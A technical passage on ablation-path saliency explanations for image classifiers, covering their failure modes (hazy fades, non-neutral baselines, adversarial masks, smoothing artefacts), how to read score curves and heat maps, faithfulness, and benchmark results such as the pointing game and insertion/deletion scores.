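A path can meet the endpoint conditions, monotonicity and constant speed and still reveal little about the image. These conditions restrict how the masks change over time, but they don't require the baseline to lack the class, the masks to be sharp, or the removed regions to have a sensible shape. Most of the resulting failures raise the retaining score, so a search that maximises the score can lead to them.

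### A fade that locates nothing

The uniform fade meets all three conditions, but it treats all pixels alike, so it can't show which ones matter. It can still score high. If the classifier gives the class a score of 1 until the blend is 70% baseline, and 0 after that, the retaining score is 0.7. In the four-region example, a fade that kept the original score of 0.9 up to the same point, then dropped to 0, would score 0.63. That is higher than the 24 removal orders' average of 0.586, even though the approximation used for them overestimates their scores.

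The predicted class can last this long because blending weakens detail without removing it. An image blended 70% toward a blurred baseline still shows edges and textures everywhere at 30% of their original contrast, which may be enough for the classifier. The score then measures how much fading the classifier tolerates and carries no information about location.

A search that starts from the uniform fade may end close to it. The 2022 version of Sagemüller and Verdier's paper includes examples in which even the most salient parts of the image are almost completely blurred, yet the original class keeps a high score. They attribute these under-saturated masks to gradients that vanished because the classifier, Inception, behaved almost like a constant function.

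Using probabilities makes the problem worse. The gradient of F equals F(1 − F) times the gradient of the log-odds, so for the same log-odds gradient, it is about 250 times smaller at F = 0.999 than at F = 0.5. An implementation can follow the gradient of the log-odds instead and still report the average of F as the score. In their 2023 revision, Sagemüller and Verdier scale each step so that no pixel's mask value changes by more than 0.7. This scaling lets even a weak gradient move the mask, and the saturation step can then enlarge the differences between pixels.

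An under-saturated mask looks like an even grey haze. A simple ratio measures how hazy it is:

haze = average of m(1 − m) over all pixels / (a(1 − a))

Here m is a pixel's mask value and a is the mask's area. Haze is 0 for a saturated mask and 1 for the uniform fade. A mask with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 over four regions has an area of 0.5 and a haze of 0.5. With values 0.4, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6, the area is the same but the haze is about 0.98.

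Rounding the mask tests whether the classifier depends on faint detail in partly replaced pixels. The rounded mask covers the same area, but it completely replaces the pixels with the highest mask values and keeps all the others. If the classifier no longer predicts the class when run on the new image, the earlier prediction depended on faint detail in the pixels that rounding replaced, and the region the mask appeared to preserve is not enough by itself to produce it.

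### A class that disappears after the last mask

If the baseline lacks the class, every path must lose the class at some point. But a program evaluates only finitely many masks, and the loss may come after the last one. Sagemüller and Verdier mention this as a reason the endpoint at the baseline may not prevent under-saturated masks in practice.

Suppose a program evaluates 20 masks, at t = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.95, and the uniform fade keeps the class score at 1 until t = 0.97. All 20 images then score 1, so the computed retaining score is 1, although the exact value is 0.97. A path that isolates the decisive region and keeps the class until t = 0.99 also gets a computed score of 1, so the score can't be used to choose it over the uniform fade. Any path that keeps the class at the 20 evaluated times does equally well, which allows the trivial explanation again.

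SEAMS preserved most of the class probability with less than 2% of the image on average, so a path that removed those pixels last could realistically keep the class past t = 0.98.

In a plot of the score, a hidden crossing appears as a flat line through the last evaluated time, followed by a vertical drop to F(x1). Evaluating more masks near the end fixes this, but the program must then weight each score by the length of its time slot. If it adds masks at 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and averages all 24 scores equally, the last 5% of the path gets 21% of the weight.

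For a finished path, repeated halving takes less computation. The program averages the last mask that keeps the class and the next mask, which loses it. It tests the result, then repeats this on the half where the class disappears. Six tests narrow a gap of 0.05 to less than 0.001. The averaged masks are valid because each lies between the two original masks at every pixel.

Halving finds a crossing but not necessarily the last one, since the class can disappear and return between two evaluated times. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) measured how steadily a classifier's confidence rises along the straight line that integrated gradients follows from baseline to image. On their scale, 1 means confidence never falls. The average was 0.69 for ResNet-18 and 0.28 for EfficientNet-v2-s. Testing a few extra masks on both sides of the crossing makes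 the user less likely to miss a return of the class.

### A baseline that still contains the class

The endpoint condition at t = 1 guarantees that the class is lost only if the classifier no longer finds it in x1. If the classifier still ranks the class first for x1, the threshold mask is all ones. It then looks as if no pixel is needed, but the problem is the baseline.

An image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for a classifier. Picard and colleagues ran ResNet50V2 on several plain baselines that showed nothing of the original image, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them. According to Choi and colleagues, models trained on blurred or otherwise altered images can be at least as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original.

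The basic check takes one run of the classifier on x1. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, formalises this check as "basic missingness", which requires the baseline's logit, the raw output for the class, to be close to zero. A near-zero logit isn't always enough for an ablation path. If a classifier has a single output for "tumour", a logit of zero means a probability of 0.5, so the classifier may still predict a tumour almost to the end of the path. Users should therefore also check F(x1) and the rank of the class.

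They should also check which class the classifier ranks first for x1. If the baseline strongly suggests a different class, the classifier may stop predicting the original class while the evidence for it is still visible, as happened with the tumour scans. Sridhar and colleagues call this kind of distortion missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class for complete and for masked images. Their brain scan classifier shifted toward predicting "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

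This bias can make a path for "tumour" lose the class too early, whatever it removes. It can also keep a path for "healthy" from ever losing the class, because the classifier labels the black baseline itself healthy. Random masks of the same area can reveal both problems. If nearly all of them lose the class, or nearly all keep it, the path's crossing time depends more on how much it masks than on where.

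Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias varies strongly with the share of the image masked. Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its outputs z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the complete image. For images, they fit a separate correction for each masked share from 0/16 to 15/16. This suits an ablation path, because constant speed fixes the masked area at each point on the path, and that area determines which correction to use.

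However, MCal doesn't make a baseline neutral. If every image ends at the same black baseline, the classifier gives them all the same output there. The best possible correction at that point returns the frequency of each class in the calibration data, so with two equally common classes, F(x1) would be 0.5. Users who calibrate the classifier should check F(x1) again afterward.

Researchers disagree about what should replace a poor baseline. Picard and colleagues argue that the baseline should depend on the classifier but not on the image, because a filling derived from the image can preserve the evidence it is meant to remove. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model would replace the snow with more snow. They instead search for an image that sets all the activations entering the classifier's last layer to zero, so that only the layer's fixed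 bias terms affect the output. In their tests, this baseline balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than existing baselines did.

Choi and colleagues argue that a fixed black, blurred or noisy baseline introduces assumptions about colour or texture that don't hold for the classifier, so they want a baseline specific to each image. They adjust a copy of the classifier by one step to make it less confident about the image. Then they alter the image until the original classifier's output for it roughly matches the adjusted copy's output for the unaltered image.

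Their default settings keep this baseline very close to the original image by limiting the total length of the change across all pixel values to 0.25. That may work for integrated gradients, but it seems less suitable for an ablation path, because replacing a region would change little that a person can see, and it would be hard to tell a loss of evidence from an adversarial effect. For ablation paths, a baseline that is independent of the image seems safer, provided it passes the check on F(x1).

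### Pixels that the baseline leaves unchanged

Replacing a pixel that is identical in x0 and x1 uses up area without changing the image, as when a blurred copy replaces the even sky. The general bound below follows from the definitions, not from experiments.

If a share u of the pixels is unchanged and the path removes them first, the score stays at F(x0) until t = u. After that, F can't fall below 0. Therefore

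retaining score ≥ u · F(x0)

If a fraction u of the pixels is unchanged, the best retaining score is at least u · F(x0), however the classifier responds to the other pixels. With u = 0.3 and F(x0) = 0.9, this bound is 0.27. For deletion, if the path removes the unchanged pixels last, the blended image equals x1 from t = 1 − u onward, so the dissipating score is at least u · (1 − F(x1)).

Some kinds of image contain many such pixels. Sridhar and colleagues fill masked patches with black and note that some of their brain scans already contain black patches, so masking those patches changes nothing. The same can happen with counterfactual baselines, which *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* recommends for medical images. A counterfactual baseline is an altered version of the scan that no longer shows the condition. If the alteration affects only 10% of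 the pixels, a path can ablate the other 90% first and keep F at F(x0) for the first 90% of the time.

Unchanged pixels can also belong to the object itself. Choi and colleagues show that integrated gradients with a black baseline failed to pick out dark features such as a boat's hull and the top of a boot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, warns that using a zero baseline conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

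An ablation path can also underrate pixels that already match the baseline. The estimated effect of masking, g · (x1 − x0), is 0 for a pixel that masking leaves unchanged and negative for a useful pixel that it changes, so the search removes the unchanged pixels first. With a black baseline, a black hull would look unimportant even if the classifier relied on it.

The visible sign is a mask that grows while the blended image stays the same. The simplest correction is to leave pixels that barely differ between x0 and x1 out of the area. Sagemüller and Verdier's definition of an ablation path allows this, because pixels can count unequally toward the area as long as their weights are positive and total 1. Pixels with a tiny weight then have almost no effect on the timing. A heat map should mark these pixels as untested, since early removal would wrongly suggest that they don't matter.

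Another option is to weight each pixel by how much it changes. Under blur, however, edges change more than smooth surfaces, so removing an edge would count as removing more area. The retaining score would then reward removing edges early.

A second baseline in a different colour tests the pixels that the first one missed. The path conditions apply only to masks, so a search can use a single path and maximise the average retaining score over several baselines. Some attribution methods similarly average over training images, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the expected baseline.

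### Masks that exploit the classifier

None of the conditions limits the shape of a mask. Sagemüller and Verdier found that a search under these conditions alone can reach very good scores with irregular masks, and that sometimes a few individual pixels are enough to preserve the class. They compare these masks to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An adversarial mask similarly gets its effect from the pattern it creates rather than from the features behind the original decision.

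Fong and Vedaldi saw the same behaviour when they searched for deletion masks. In a photograph of a cup, the search produced structured swirls along the rim. In another image, it produced sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole. They found that constant colours and noise were more likely than blur to cause this, because they can create strong colour contrasts.

To remedy this, they shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step and optimised the average score, so that the result couldn't depend on exact positions. They also kept the mask smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and using a coarse grid of mask values, each covering about 8 × 8 pixels of the enlarged mask.

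Sagemüller and Verdier smooth the masks on a path by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Smoothing is compatible with the path conditions. If one mask is at least as large as another everywhere, it remains so after both are smoothed, and masks of all zeros or all ones don't change. The area may change slightly near the image borders, but re-timing corrects this.

The 2023 revision tests how wide the smoothing should be, using ResNet50 on 100 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. With little smoothing, a group of paths had very high scores, but this group disappeared at a width of about 5 pixels. Accuracy in the pointing game, which checks whether the most strongly marked pixel lies on the labelled object, was highest at 7 pixels.

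This suggests that the highest scores were adversarial. If they had come from unusually clear evidence, a few pixels of smoothing should not have eliminated the whole group. But 7 pixels is only a starting point for other classifiers and image sizes, because the test covered one network and scored pairs of paths, one that keeps the class and one that loses it, instead of using the plain retaining score.

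A very high score can therefore come from an uninformative path as well as from an informative one. For a classifier that switches abruptly from 1 to 0, a retaining score of 0.98 means that the classifier still detects the class until only 2% of the image is left. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 1,000 pixels. They could form a patch of about 32 × 32 pixels showing a bee's head or be specks scattered across the image, and the score would be the same. A baseline that still contains the class, a large unchanged area or a hidden crossing could also produce a score this high.

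Sagemüller and Verdier cite the near-perfect scores their search reaches without smoothing as evidence that it often comes close to the best possible path. That conclusion is reasonable, but a path that scores well can still be a poor explanation, because a better search is also better at finding adversarial masks.

A quick test is to shift the threshold mask by a few pixels. If the mask relies on exact positions, the classifier will usually stop recognising the class. Another control is to search for a path that maximises the score of a class absent from the image. If that path also scores highly, the masks are flexible enough to create evidence, and we can conclude little from the score for the original class.

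These tests don't protect against a classifier built to deceive. Sagemüller and Verdier note that a classifier could detect altered images and respond to them differently, which they call "Volkswagening". Sridhar and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a model's use of race or gender by exploiting how the model responds to masked inputs. Other explanation methods that rely on altered images share this weakness.

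### Smoothing into a corner

Wider smoothing makes adversarial patterns harder to form, but it also prevents the mask from isolating small features. In Sagemüller and Verdier's example of a bee photograph, too much smoothing pushes the mask into a corner, away from anything useful.

The geometry of smoothing probably explains this. Suppose a mask keeps a disc in the middle of the image, and the smoothing is a Gaussian average whose width, σ, equals the disc's radius. The keep value at the disc's centre falls from 1 to 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 0.39. Now suppose the mask instead keeps a quarter disc in a corner, with the same area and twice the radius. If σ stays the same and the average uses only pixels inside the image, the keep value at the corner falls only to 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.86.

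The saturation step then pushes 0.39 toward 0 and 0.86 toward 1, so the disc in the middle fades and the one in the corner remains, regardless of what the image shows. After several rounds, the path may be able to keep only a region in the corner sharply.

When paths are uninformative, the final region is typically in a corner for many unrelated images, and the class is often lost early. An object can also be in a corner, so repeating the search with half the smoothing width helps distinguish the two cases. A region that reflects evidence should stay roughly where it was, while one created by the smoothing will probably move.

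For the pointing game, Sagemüller and Verdier reduce mask values near the border before choosing the most strongly marked pixel. This helps when objects are near the centre, and they acknowledge that it amounts to using prior knowledge of where objects are. It also prevents them from correctly locating objects close to the border. The path may still end in a corner, because the adjustment changes only how they read the mask.

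### A checklist for a finished path

1. Run the classifier on x1. Choose another baseline if the class still ranks first or a different class has a high score.
2. Measure the share of pixels that are nearly the same in x0 and x1, and leave them out of the area.
3. Compare the path's retaining score with that of the uniform fade.
4. Find the two evaluated masks between which the class disappears, and add more masks there and near t = 1.
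5. Round the threshold mask to 0 and 1 at the same area and check that the class survives.
6. Shift the threshold mask by a few pixels, then try it with a second baseline.
7. Repeat the search with half and twice the smoothing width, and be suspicious of a region that moves to a corner.

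## Reading a path and choosing what it should show

A finished path consists of masks and the classifier's scores for the blended images. We can plot the scores, study a single mask, or merge all the masks into a heat map. The conclusions we can draw depend on which of these we do and on whether the search tried to keep the class or lose it. We start with a path that keeps the class, meaning one with a high retaining score.

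### The score curve

The score curve plots F against t. Because removed pixels stay removed, a drop in F comes from the pixels being replaced at that moment. Where the curve is flat, the pixels being replaced make no difference at that stage, though they might matter in another combination, as A does in the four-region example when B and C are gone.

The curve can also rise. In the 2022 version of their paper, Sagemüller and Verdier show a path for their photograph of a bee. The search was for a high "bee" score, yet the path removes the bee's head and wing first. The classifier's other outputs show that it associates these parts mainly with "fly", so they count against "bee". The path then removes background while the score hardly changes. The masks are blurry in this stretch, and they conclude that the exact locations matter little there. Finally, the masks sharpen around some other parts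 of the bee, and the score drops rapidly once these disappear.

A retaining path removes opposing evidence early because the higher score then lasts for the rest of the path. The best orders in the four-region example start with D for the same reason. So the first pixels removed may be irrelevant or may be strong evidence against the class, and readers can tell which only from the curve. It helps to plot the strongest competing classes in the same graph. Class probabilities add up to 1, so removing evidence for "fly" can raise the "bee" score even if the network's raw output for "bee" stays the same.

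### The threshold mask

The threshold mask is the last mask on the path at which the classifier still ranks the class first. Sagemüller and Verdier find that it is typically the most insightful part of the path, because it keeps just enough of the image to keep the class ranked first. In their examples, it keeps the chuck of a power drill and the brass keys of a saxophone.

A path can also reveal unexpected evidence. In one photograph from the "computer mouse" class, the mouse is outside the frame. The path for that class ends on some cables and an edge of the screen. A path for "computer keyboard" in the same photograph ends on the keyboard and another part of the screen.

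As this pair of results suggests, a user can ask about any class, including one that the classifier didn't choose. The Inception network labelled another photograph "keyboard", although it also contains a mouse. A path for "computer mouse" narrowed down to the mouse, which Inception then classified correctly. A second network, EfficientNet, correctly labelled the whole photograph "mouse", but apparently relied on the background to do so.

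Ranking first can be a weak requirement when there are a thousand classes. In the washbasin photograph that Kelly and Chockler studied, a small region was sufficient for "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04, against 0.6 for the full image. So they also define explanations that must keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. On a path, we can apply this by taking the last mask for which F is at least δ · F(x0). For the order D, A, C, B, a δ of 0.9 requires a score of at least 0.81 and gives BC, while a δ of 0.2 requires at least 0.18 and gives B alone. A threshold mask is much easier to interpret when its score is printed beside it.

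### The average mask

People often want one heat map instead of a sequence. The simplest way to get one is to average each pixel's mask value over the whole path. On a saturated path, a pixel's mask value is 0 before its removal time τ and 1 afterwards, so

average mask = ∫ φ(t, r) dt = 0 · τ + 1 · (1 − τ) = 1 − τ

A pixel removed at t = 0.8 has the value 0 for 80% of the path and 1 for the other 20%, so its average is 0.2. On a retaining path the important pixels are removed last and have the lowest averages. A heat map therefore usually shows τ instead of the average, so that important pixels look bright. When pixels fade gradually, the average depends on the whole fade. In the four-region example, each region fades evenly over a quarter of the path, so its average is 1 minus the midpoint of its fade: 0.875 for D, 0.625 for A, 0.375 for C and 0.125 for B.

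Constant speed spreads the removal times evenly between 0 and 1, so every saturated path gives this map the same distribution of values, whatever the image and the classifier. The map's average is always 0.5, and a tenth of the pixels always score above 0.9.

Suppose a bee fills 10% of a photograph and only the bee affects the classifier's score. The background pixels still receive removal times from 0 to 0.9, so the map ranks them all despite their irrelevance. If the bee had no effect either and every image got the same score, all paths would do equally well, and any saturated path would still rank every pixel and show a brightest region. The heat map would look normal, although checking F(x1) would reveal the problem. Only a path with partly faded pixels can leave pixels tied, as the uniform fade does by giving every pixel an average of 0.5.

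Neither the map nor the removal times behind it measure the size of any effect, so we need the score curve for that. Along D, A, C, B, removing D raises the score by 0.05, and removing A, C and B then lowers it by 0.05, 0.7 and 0.2. These changes add up to the total drop of 0.9, but they depend on the order of removal. If B is removed before C, removing B lowers the score by 0.7 and removing C lowers it by 0.2.

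### Keeping the class or losing it

A dissipating path starts with the pixels whose removal does the most damage, so its heat map is read in the opposite order to a retaining path's, with the important pixels removed early. If the best dissipating path were the best retaining path in reverse, we would need only one ranking for both.

Researchers have long tested heat maps in both directions. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compares altering the highest-scoring pixels first, the lowest-scoring first, and pixels in random order. On average over the test images, the network's score falls fastest when the highest-scoring pixels are altered first. But a ranking can pass this test without being the best in either direction, and in the four-region example no ranking is the best in both.

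| Order of removal | Where it comes from | Retaining score | Dissipating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, C, B | Best retaining order | 0.7375 | 0.2625 |
| B, C, A, D | Its reverse | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| B, A, C, D | Best dissipating order | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| D, C, A, B | Its reverse | 0.6625 | 0.3375 |

Swapping B and C in the best orders doesn't change the scores. Both paths remove A second, so reversing one best order can't give the other. The retaining path removes A second because A adds little while B and C are both present. The dissipating path removes B first, so B and C are no longer both present and A is the strongest remaining evidence. Removing A then lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2, while removing C would lower it only to 0.4.

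A similar difference appears in medical images. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a region sufficient if keeping it nearly preserves the classifier's output, and necessary if removing it brings the output close to what it would be when none of the original image is left. In the paper's examples of brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every one.

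In one scan from this experiment, removing the necessary region left an output of about 0.64, the same as for the average scan used as the baseline. The region was necessary in the paper's sense, but the output would still count as a haemorrhage with a cut-off of 0.5. An ablation path with this baseline would therefore fail the check on F(x1).

The same paper examines a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of faces. The sufficient region contains only the smile. But when a generative model fills in that region using the rest of the face, it consistently produces another smile, because other parts of the face still suggest one. The necessary region also includes the dimples and eyes. When the model fills in this larger region, about half of the generated faces no longer smile.

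A retaining path therefore suits someone who wants to know whether the classifier can reach its decision from reasonable evidence, or from a patch of snow. A dissipating path is better for finding all the evidence, such as every haemorrhage in a scan, but it is more vulnerable to adversarial masks.

On a dissipating path, the useful mask is the first one at which the class no longer ranks first, and the region it has removed is the part that matters. We should also note which class takes over. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a colobus monkey that a network relabels as a guenon, another monkey, once the crucial pixels around the muzzle are hidden. Those pixels distinguish the colobus from the guenon, so the evidence for "monkey" must lie elsewhere. In their ladybug photograph, "leaf beetle" takes over.

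The answers to the two questions usually overlap. Kelly and Chockler prove that every sufficient region shares pixels with every region whose removal loses the class, if revealing more of the image never undoes a correct classification. If the two regions were separate, removing the second would leave the first intact, and the classifier would still predict the class. In our example, with a threshold of 0.5, the best paths give BC as the sufficient region and AB as the region whose removal loses the class, and both contain B. Real classifiers violate the condition, so an overlap is likely but not certain.

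### Combining the two scores

In their 2023 revision, Sagemüller and Verdier add two scores that ask about keeping and losing the class together. The contrastive score uses one path. At each time it compares the image under the mask with the image under the opposite mask, which shows exactly what the path has removed. Up to scaling, we can write it as

contrastive score = ∫ [F(image blended with φ(t)) − F(image blended with 1 − φ(t))] dt

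The first term is the retaining score. The second term is the average score along the reversed path, which is also a valid ablation path. The contrastive score is high when the parts that remain longest preserve the class and removing those parts first would destroy it. It suits a user who can show only one map and wants it to serve both purposes. In the four-region example, the order D, A, C, B scores 0.7375 − 0.475 = 0.2625, and no other order scores higher. The order D, C, A, B, which is the reverse of the best dissipating order, scores 0.2375.

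*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* combines the two demands for a single region by minimising a weighted sum of two distances, one between the original output and the output with only the region kept, and the other between the baseline output and the output with only the region removed. If the weights are equal and both scores lie between F(x1) and F(x0), this is equivalent to maximising F with only the region kept minus F with only the region removed. The contrastive score averages this difference over all region sizes.

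A region that must be both sufficient and necessary can be much larger than one that only has to be sufficient. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments, the sufficient regions their tool found covered about 4% of the image on average. Regions that were also necessary, and that matched the confidence of the full image, covered about 53%, though part of this increase comes from the confidence requirement. Requiring both properties may also give nearly the same result as requiring one. In the brain scans, the combined region was nearly identical to the necessary region, and in our example the order with the best contrastive score is also a best retaining order.

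The paired-path score lets each question have its own path. With φ for the path that should keep the class and χ for the path that should lose it, we can write it, again up to scaling, as

paired-path score = ∫ [F(image blended with φ(t)) − F(image blended with χ(t))] dt

Both paths have constant speed, so the two images at any time t contain equal shares of the original. Ideally the classifier still recognises the class in one but not in the other, and the differences between the two masks then show what the classification depends on. This comparison would reveal little if the masks had almost nothing in common, so the algorithm has an optional step, called pinching, that brings the two paths closer together.

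Take the pair of paths that remove regions in the orders D, A, C, B and B, A, C, D. After one, two and three removals, the first path keeps ABC, BC and B, and the second keeps ACD, CD and D. At each stage they differ only in that the first has B where the second has D, which changes the score by 0.35, 0.7 and 0.2. Including the start, where both paths show the full image, the average difference is 0.3125. The best pair always scores at least as high as the best single path does on the contrastive score, because a path and its reverse are one possible pair. Here it scores 0.05 higher.

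Sagemüller and Verdier locate the object in a photograph using a contrastive path's mask at the class transition, where the classifier stops recognising the class. We can also average the path's masks as before. For a pair, a natural heat map is the average mask of χ minus the average mask of φ. On saturated paths, this equals a pixel's removal time on φ minus its removal time on χ. It is positive for pixels that help keep the class on φ and whose early loss helps destroy it on χ.

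This gives B 0.75, A and C 0, and D −0.75. Unlike a map from one saturated path, the difference map can give a pixel 0, which means that the pixel is ablated at the same time on both paths. But C is interchangeable with B, so its 0 only reflects which of the best pairs the search found. This example has four equally good pairs, and averaging their maps gives B and C 0.375 each, A 0 and D −0.75. On a real image, repeating the search with different random starts could reveal such arbitrary values. Both combined scores need two classifier evaluations at each time instead of one.

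### Are ablation paths faithful?

Sagemüller and Verdier argue that their method is faithful because every point on a path corresponds to "a concrete input to the network", and anyone can inspect the result. They take the term from *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), where Weller calls explanations faithful if they "accurately convey a true understanding without hiding important details". Weller admits that this is hard to define precisely and compares it to a witness's promise to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth.

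A path does well on the first part of that promise, because anyone with the classifier, the image, the baseline and a mask can rebuild the blended image and check its score. How the search found the mask doesn't affect whether a statement like "with only B and C kept, and this baseline everywhere else, the classifier gives 0.9" is true. A poor search may produce a less useful path, but it can't make the reported scores wrong. Most heat maps can't be checked this way, because a value of 0.3 on a pixel doesn't specify what the classifier will output for any particular image.

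This assurance covers only the masks that the program evaluated, not the average mask. Blending the image with the average mask from the four-region example, which puts 87.5% baseline in D and 12.5% in B, produces an image that is not on the path and that the classifier has never scored.

Making a path complete is harder than making it correct. Every score along D, A, C, B is correct, but the path doesn't show that A is useful on its own.

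A stricter definition of faithfulness concerns the classifier's internal process. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), a paper on language models, uses Jacovi and Goldberg's wording that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An ablation path records how the classifier responds to altered images, and the classifier can reach the right output on those images through a different process from the one it used on the original.

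Gupta and colleagues explain that keeping the class doesn't prove that the kept pixels caused the original decision, because the positions of the replaced pixels can also carry a signal. They used a network that labelled a photograph "bird" with a probability of at least 0.99 and gave "frog" at most 0.00001. They optimised a smooth mask for "frog" and revealed the pixels in the order of the mask's values, with grey everywhere else. The average probability of "frog" along this sequence was about 0.71. Every image in the sequence was a real input with a checkable output, but the sequence can't explain why the network would label the original photograph "frog", because the network labelled it "bird".

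They call the missing property soundness. A method is sound if its score for a label doesn't greatly exceed the label's probability on the full image. Checking this for an ablation path means extending the earlier absent-class control to several labels and comparing each label's retaining score with F(x0) for that label.

The baseline also limits the claim. Sagemüller and Verdier show two photographs where changing the blur strength changes the path noticeably, though not fundamentally. A threshold mask therefore supports a claim about one particular baseline. Kelly and Chockler define a stronger kind of explanation that must keep the class under every masking in a chosen set. We could apply this to a path by testing its threshold mask against several baselines and reporting every result, including failures.

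Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* found more than one minimal sufficient region in about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, even when any two regions could share at most one of the image's 49 patches. Weller points out that a company could choose whichever faithful explanation best serves its own interests. With ablation paths, it could choose the baseline, the score and which of the tied paths to show.

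Common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One test, called sufficiency, measures how much the score drops when only the selected features remain. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much it drops when those features are removed. A good explanation has a small drop in the first test and a large one in the second.

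In the four-region example, keeping only BC does not lower the model's output, while keeping only AB lowers it by 0.3, so BC does better on sufficiency. Removing BC lowers the output by 0.5 and removing AB lowers it by 0.7, so AB does better on comprehensiveness. The retaining score averages the sufficiency test over all sizes, and the dissipating score averages the comprehensiveness test in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle which test to use, and that anyone who uses a test has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation.

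In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary between models, tasks and even single inputs. This suits ablation paths because a user can test one path against other baselines and labels, and trust it to the extent that the tests support it, without deciding whether the method is faithful in general.

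## Testing path explanations against benchmarks

Researchers usually compare saliency methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with a rule for scoring each method's heat maps. Some benchmarks compare the maps with objects that people have marked in the images. Others mask pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the classifier's output changes.

### The pointing game

The pointing game checks only the pixel with the highest value in each heat map. A method scores a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the class in question, and a miss otherwise. In their 2023 revision, Sagemüller and Verdier played the game with ResNet50 on the first 1,000 images of COCO and of VOC07, an older collection of labelled photographs. The table compares their best path method with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's late layers, and with a rule that always points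 at the centre of the image. The difficult part of COCO contains smaller objects that appear alongside objects of other classes.

| Method | COCO, all | COCO, difficult | VOC07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best path method | 49.3% | 41.0% | 84.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 57.1% | 49.2% | 90.5% |
| Always the centre | 26.0% | 15.4% | 70.9% |

Grad-CAM did better in every column, although it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, while a path needs roughly 1,000 classifier evaluations. The results are from 2023 and used a network that was already old, so they are a poor guide to how path methods would rank today.

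The high scores on VOC07 are due in large part to photographers placing their subjects near the centre. Always pointing at the centre of the image misses 29.1% of the time on VOC07. The best path method misses 15.7% of the time, a 46% reduction, while Grad-CAM reduces misses by 67%. On COCO, the reductions relative to pointing at the centre are 31% for the path method and 42% for Grad-CAM. The path method also benefited somewhat from the central placement of subjects, through the border adjustment described earlier.

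A smaller test on 100 COCO images compared different scores for the same kind of path. The plain retaining path reached 30.2%, hardly better than the centre rule on the larger set, while paired paths reached 48.3%. With so few images, chance can easily move a result by five points, but probably not by 18. Paired paths probably did better because a retaining path needs only one sufficient patch, wherever it lies, while a pair must also find evidence whose removal destroys the class.

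The 2022 version of the paper reported more favorable results from tests on single classes. For photographs of bees, the path method scored 83%, against 46% for Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations. Sagemüller and Verdier later stated that such tests were not representative. Objects of one class tend to have similar sizes and positions, so a smoothing width that works for bees may not work for trucks.

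The pointing game measures whether a map agrees with a person about where the object is. Even in a representative result, a miss could mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier used something other than the object. A faithful map for the polar bear classifier from the first section would peak on the snow and miss every time. A map that correctly marked the tennis player's shorts as the basis for the label "racket" would also miss. A method that always marks the most object-like thing in the picture would score better on both images, but it would hide the most useful finding, which is that the classifier relied on the snow or the shorts.

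A hit is weak evidence too. In the four-region example, the dog covers A, B and C, so all 18 of the 24 removal orders that don't end with D score a hit, though their retaining scores range from 0.475 to 0.7375. The game can show that a method finds objects, which is useful for locating them, but it can't establish that the map describes the classifier.

### Every heat map is a path

Insertion and deletion curves don't require images with labeled objects. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, beginning with those the saliency map ranks highest. Deletion starts from the original image and sets pixels to zero in the same order. With a good map, the class score should rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion.

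For an image with d pixels, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define the area under the insertion curve as an average. With the class score as the measure, it is

insertion score = (1/d) · Σ F(top i pixels kept, baseline elsewhere), from i = 1 to d

Reading the insertion curve backwards turns the heat map into a removal order that starts with the lowest-ranked pixel. The mask is 0 everywhere at the start and 1 everywhere at the end, which satisfies the endpoint conditions. No removed pixel returns, so the path is monotone, and each step replaces the same share of the image, so its speed is constant. Every heat map therefore defines an ablation path, and the heat map's insertion score is that path's retaining score.

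A map that ranks the four regions B, C, A, D gives kept sets of B, BC, ABC and ABCD. Their average score is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.95 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7375, the same as the order D, A, C, B scored earlier. Some implementations also count the empty set and average the two ends of each step, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. The same map then scores 0.625. With tens of thousands of small steps, the two versions give practically equal scores.

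The deletion score is 1 minus a dissipating score. For the same ranking, deletion removes B, C, A and then D, which gives 0.475. Møller and colleagues state that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 if both use the same baseline. This depends on their formula for deletion, which removes the top-ranked features last and so goes through the same images as insertion. The usual test removes the top-ranked pixels first, and the two areas need not have a fixed sum. Here they add up to 0.7375 + 0.475 = 1.2125.

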